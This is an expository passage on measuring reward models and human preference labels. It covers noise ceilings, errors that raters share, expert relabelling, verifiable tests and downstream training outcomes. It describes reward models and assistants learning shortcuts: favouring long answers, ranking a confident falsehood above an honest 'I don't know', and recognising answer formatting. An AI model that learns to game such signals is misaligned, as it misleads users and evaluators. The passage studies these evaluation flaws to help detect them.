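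Individual workers' ratings were so noisy that beating them was not very difficult. If the agreement figures behave roughly like correlations, a single rating had a reliability of about 0.2, and a perfect predictor of the workers' shared opinion would have scored about 0.75. By that estimate, o3 did better than a typical worker but still scored well below 0.75.

Some published ceilings are themselves unreliable. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five designers compare AI-generated graphics, reports that a single designer matches the majority of the other four 74.1% of the time. But its formula divides the larger number of votes by five, which counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority. Five people tossing coins would score about 69% by this formula. In a 3–2 split, the formula gives 60%. Comparing each designer with only the other four gives 30% if ties count as half, because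 the other four are either tied 2–2 or split 3–1 against that designer.

*TASTE* also warns that any accuracy above 78% is suspicious and probably means that test labels have leaked into the training data or that the labels are wrong. Accuracy that high is a sensible reason to investigate. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) makes this a fixed rule. It estimates the ceiling from half of the raters, scores the model against the other half, and treats a result clearly above the ceiling as a warning sign instead of proof of superhuman performance.

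### Scores inflated by shared errors

Checking for disagreement between raters can't detect errors that the raters share. Suppose raters choose the better answer 90% of the time in 80% of pairs. In the other 20%, the worse answer is longer and looks more thorough, so raters choose the better one only 30% of the time. Now suppose we test two measures on these pairs. The first always picks the better answer, and the second has learned to pick the longer answer in the misleading pairs.

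| | Always picks the better answer | Follows the raters on length |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Score against one rater's choice | 78% | 86% |
| Score against the majority of 25 | 80% | over 99% |

The measure that is wrong on a fifth of pairs gets the higher score, and the extra votes widen its lead. Its score of 86% is above the true noise ceiling, the 78% that a perfect measure would score. The developer would not notice, because raters agree on 77% of pairs, which the formula for independent errors converts to an apparent ceiling of 87%. A score just below that ceiling looks excellent. Testing on a separate half of the raters would not reveal the problem either, because they make the same mistake.

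If training on the second measure then taught an assistant to write long answers that seem thorough, a new test with similar raters would show an improvement.

The workers who rated answers for Anthropic's early data shared an error. They often preferred answers with broken web links, even though Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful". More subtle falsehoods would be harder to catch than a broken link, which takes seconds to check. On a separate set of comparisons, the preference model's three most confident mistakes were all failures of honesty. In the worst, it scored a detailed but inaccurate explanation of American presidential elections far above a reply that admitted not knowing the answer.

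Answer length affects the scores that some recent reward models give. RM-Bench includes short and long versions of the same correct and incorrect answers. A reward model trained on the English part of HelpSteer3 scored a short correct answer above a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was long. For a model trained on the multilingual part, the drop was smaller, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Developers can see this effect of length because RM-Bench's labels don't depend on which answer a rater finds more impressive.

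### What repeated ratings and expert labels can fix

Repeated ratings help a developer find out which kind of disagreement a test contains. In the noise-ceiling table, both kinds produced 73% agreement, but guessing on close pairs produced almost twice as many 3–2 splits. A developer can collect five votes on a random sample of a few hundred pairs to see which pattern fits, then use single votes for the rest of the test. Methods such as Dawid-Skene can also estimate each rater's accuracy from the repeated votes.

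Repeated ratings improve the labels less than they would if raters' errors were independent. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were correct on 75.1% of the 1,918 sentences in the full set. If errors were independent, a majority of five such raters would be correct about 90% of the time. The actual majorities, from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were correct 80.6% of the time. Errors must have clustered on certain sentences, where raters were either guessing or misled in the same way.

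Jain and colleagues could measure this only because they also had labels from raters they describe as high quality. By those labels, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the crowd's majority. If the majority's ratings had been the answer key, the fact-checker would have scored only about 73%, assuming the two made errors independently. Testing a learned measure that is more accurate than its raters therefore requires better labels than they can provide.

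Experts can also estimate e directly by checking a random sample of the crowd's labels. If they find 30 errors in 200 labels, the error rate is about 15%, with a margin of error of 5 points, and the ceiling is probably between 80% and 90%. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a caller has finished speaking, uses this approach. It estimates that 97.1% of the labels are correct, based on 197 clips that one person listened to, and says that accuracy well above that "would mean agreeing with labeller error". The best model scored 86.1%, so wrong labels were not what limited its score.

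The careful listener was also wrong on three of the 197 clips. All seven of the dataset's labellers had disagreed with the listener on those clips and turned out to be right. Expert labels are also much less certain on open-ended work such as research reports, where agreement among PhD-level annotators was 63%.

Experts may also rate responses by different criteria from those used in a benchmark. HelpSteer3's programming raters had worked in software engineering and were instructed to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their choices scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's programming questions, where only correctness counts. Wang and colleagues suggest that this mismatch explains the low score. If so, the model may have learned the raters' preferences well but still be unreliable for assessing whether code works.

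### Tests with checkable outcomes

When a program labels answers by running code or checking whether an answer follows an instruction, fatigue and a preference for long answers don't affect the labels, so a perfect measure can score close to 100%. This avoids most of the problems with the noise ceiling. However, these labels cover only part of what people ask, and a high score in mathematics is weak evidence that a measure can judge a letter of condolence.

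Answers can also contain clues unrelated to their quality. In the original RewardBench, correct solutions to mathematics problems put the final result in a box, while incorrect ones put it under a heading, so a reward model could do well by recognising the format. Wang and colleagues cite this as one reason they no longer use the benchmark. Another is that the best models already scored above 95%.

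RM-Bench reduces this risk by making the correct and incorrect answers nearly identical. Developers can apply the same idea to crowd data by adding pairs in which the usual clues favor the wrong answer, such as a long answer with a wrong date and a short one with the right date. They could then report the score on those pairs separately. In the length example, that score would distinguish a measure that is always right from one that is always wrong on those pairs.

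### Whether a better measure produces a better assistant

Developers use a reward model to choose better answers or to train a model to write them, so they can test it by using it this way and measuring the quality of the answers. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each question in a large set, then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best one. They scored the chosen answers with existing tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Reward models with higher scores on RewardBench 2 generally picked better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

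The connection was much weaker when reward models guided training. Malik and colleagues trained the same assistant with 17 reward models. Before training, the assistant averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised this average to around 60, as long as they started from the same line of models as the assistant and learned from similar requests. Some of the highest-scoring reward models started from a version of the same base model with different later training, and these often did not improve the assistant. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

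A reward model with a lower benchmark score can train the better assistant. Wang and colleagues trained copies of the same assistant with their English and multilingual reward models.

| | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score on RM-Bench | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Reward model's score on JudgeBench | 73.7% | 69.4% |
| Trained assistant's score on MT Bench | 9.24 | 8.81 |
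| Trained assistant's score on Arena Hard | 87.0 | 69.8 |

A developer who relied on RM-Bench would have chosen the reward model that led to the weaker assistant. But the final tests may also be biased. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, graded the answers on MT Bench, and the English reward model was the one that long answers could mislead. If GPT-4 Turbo also favors long answers, part of the advantage of the assistant trained with the English model may be another shared error. The graders rated that assistant higher, but the results don't show whether users would have been better off with it.

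A company could compare an old measure with a new one by randomly assigning users to assistants trained with each. It would compare the users' own ratings and outcomes that no rater has to judge, such as whether a refund arrived or whether a customer had to contact the company again about the same problem. The differences may be small, and the company would need about 4,100 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 63% in the share of problems solved. That is a large experiment for a research team, but a popular assistant may have that many users within minutes.
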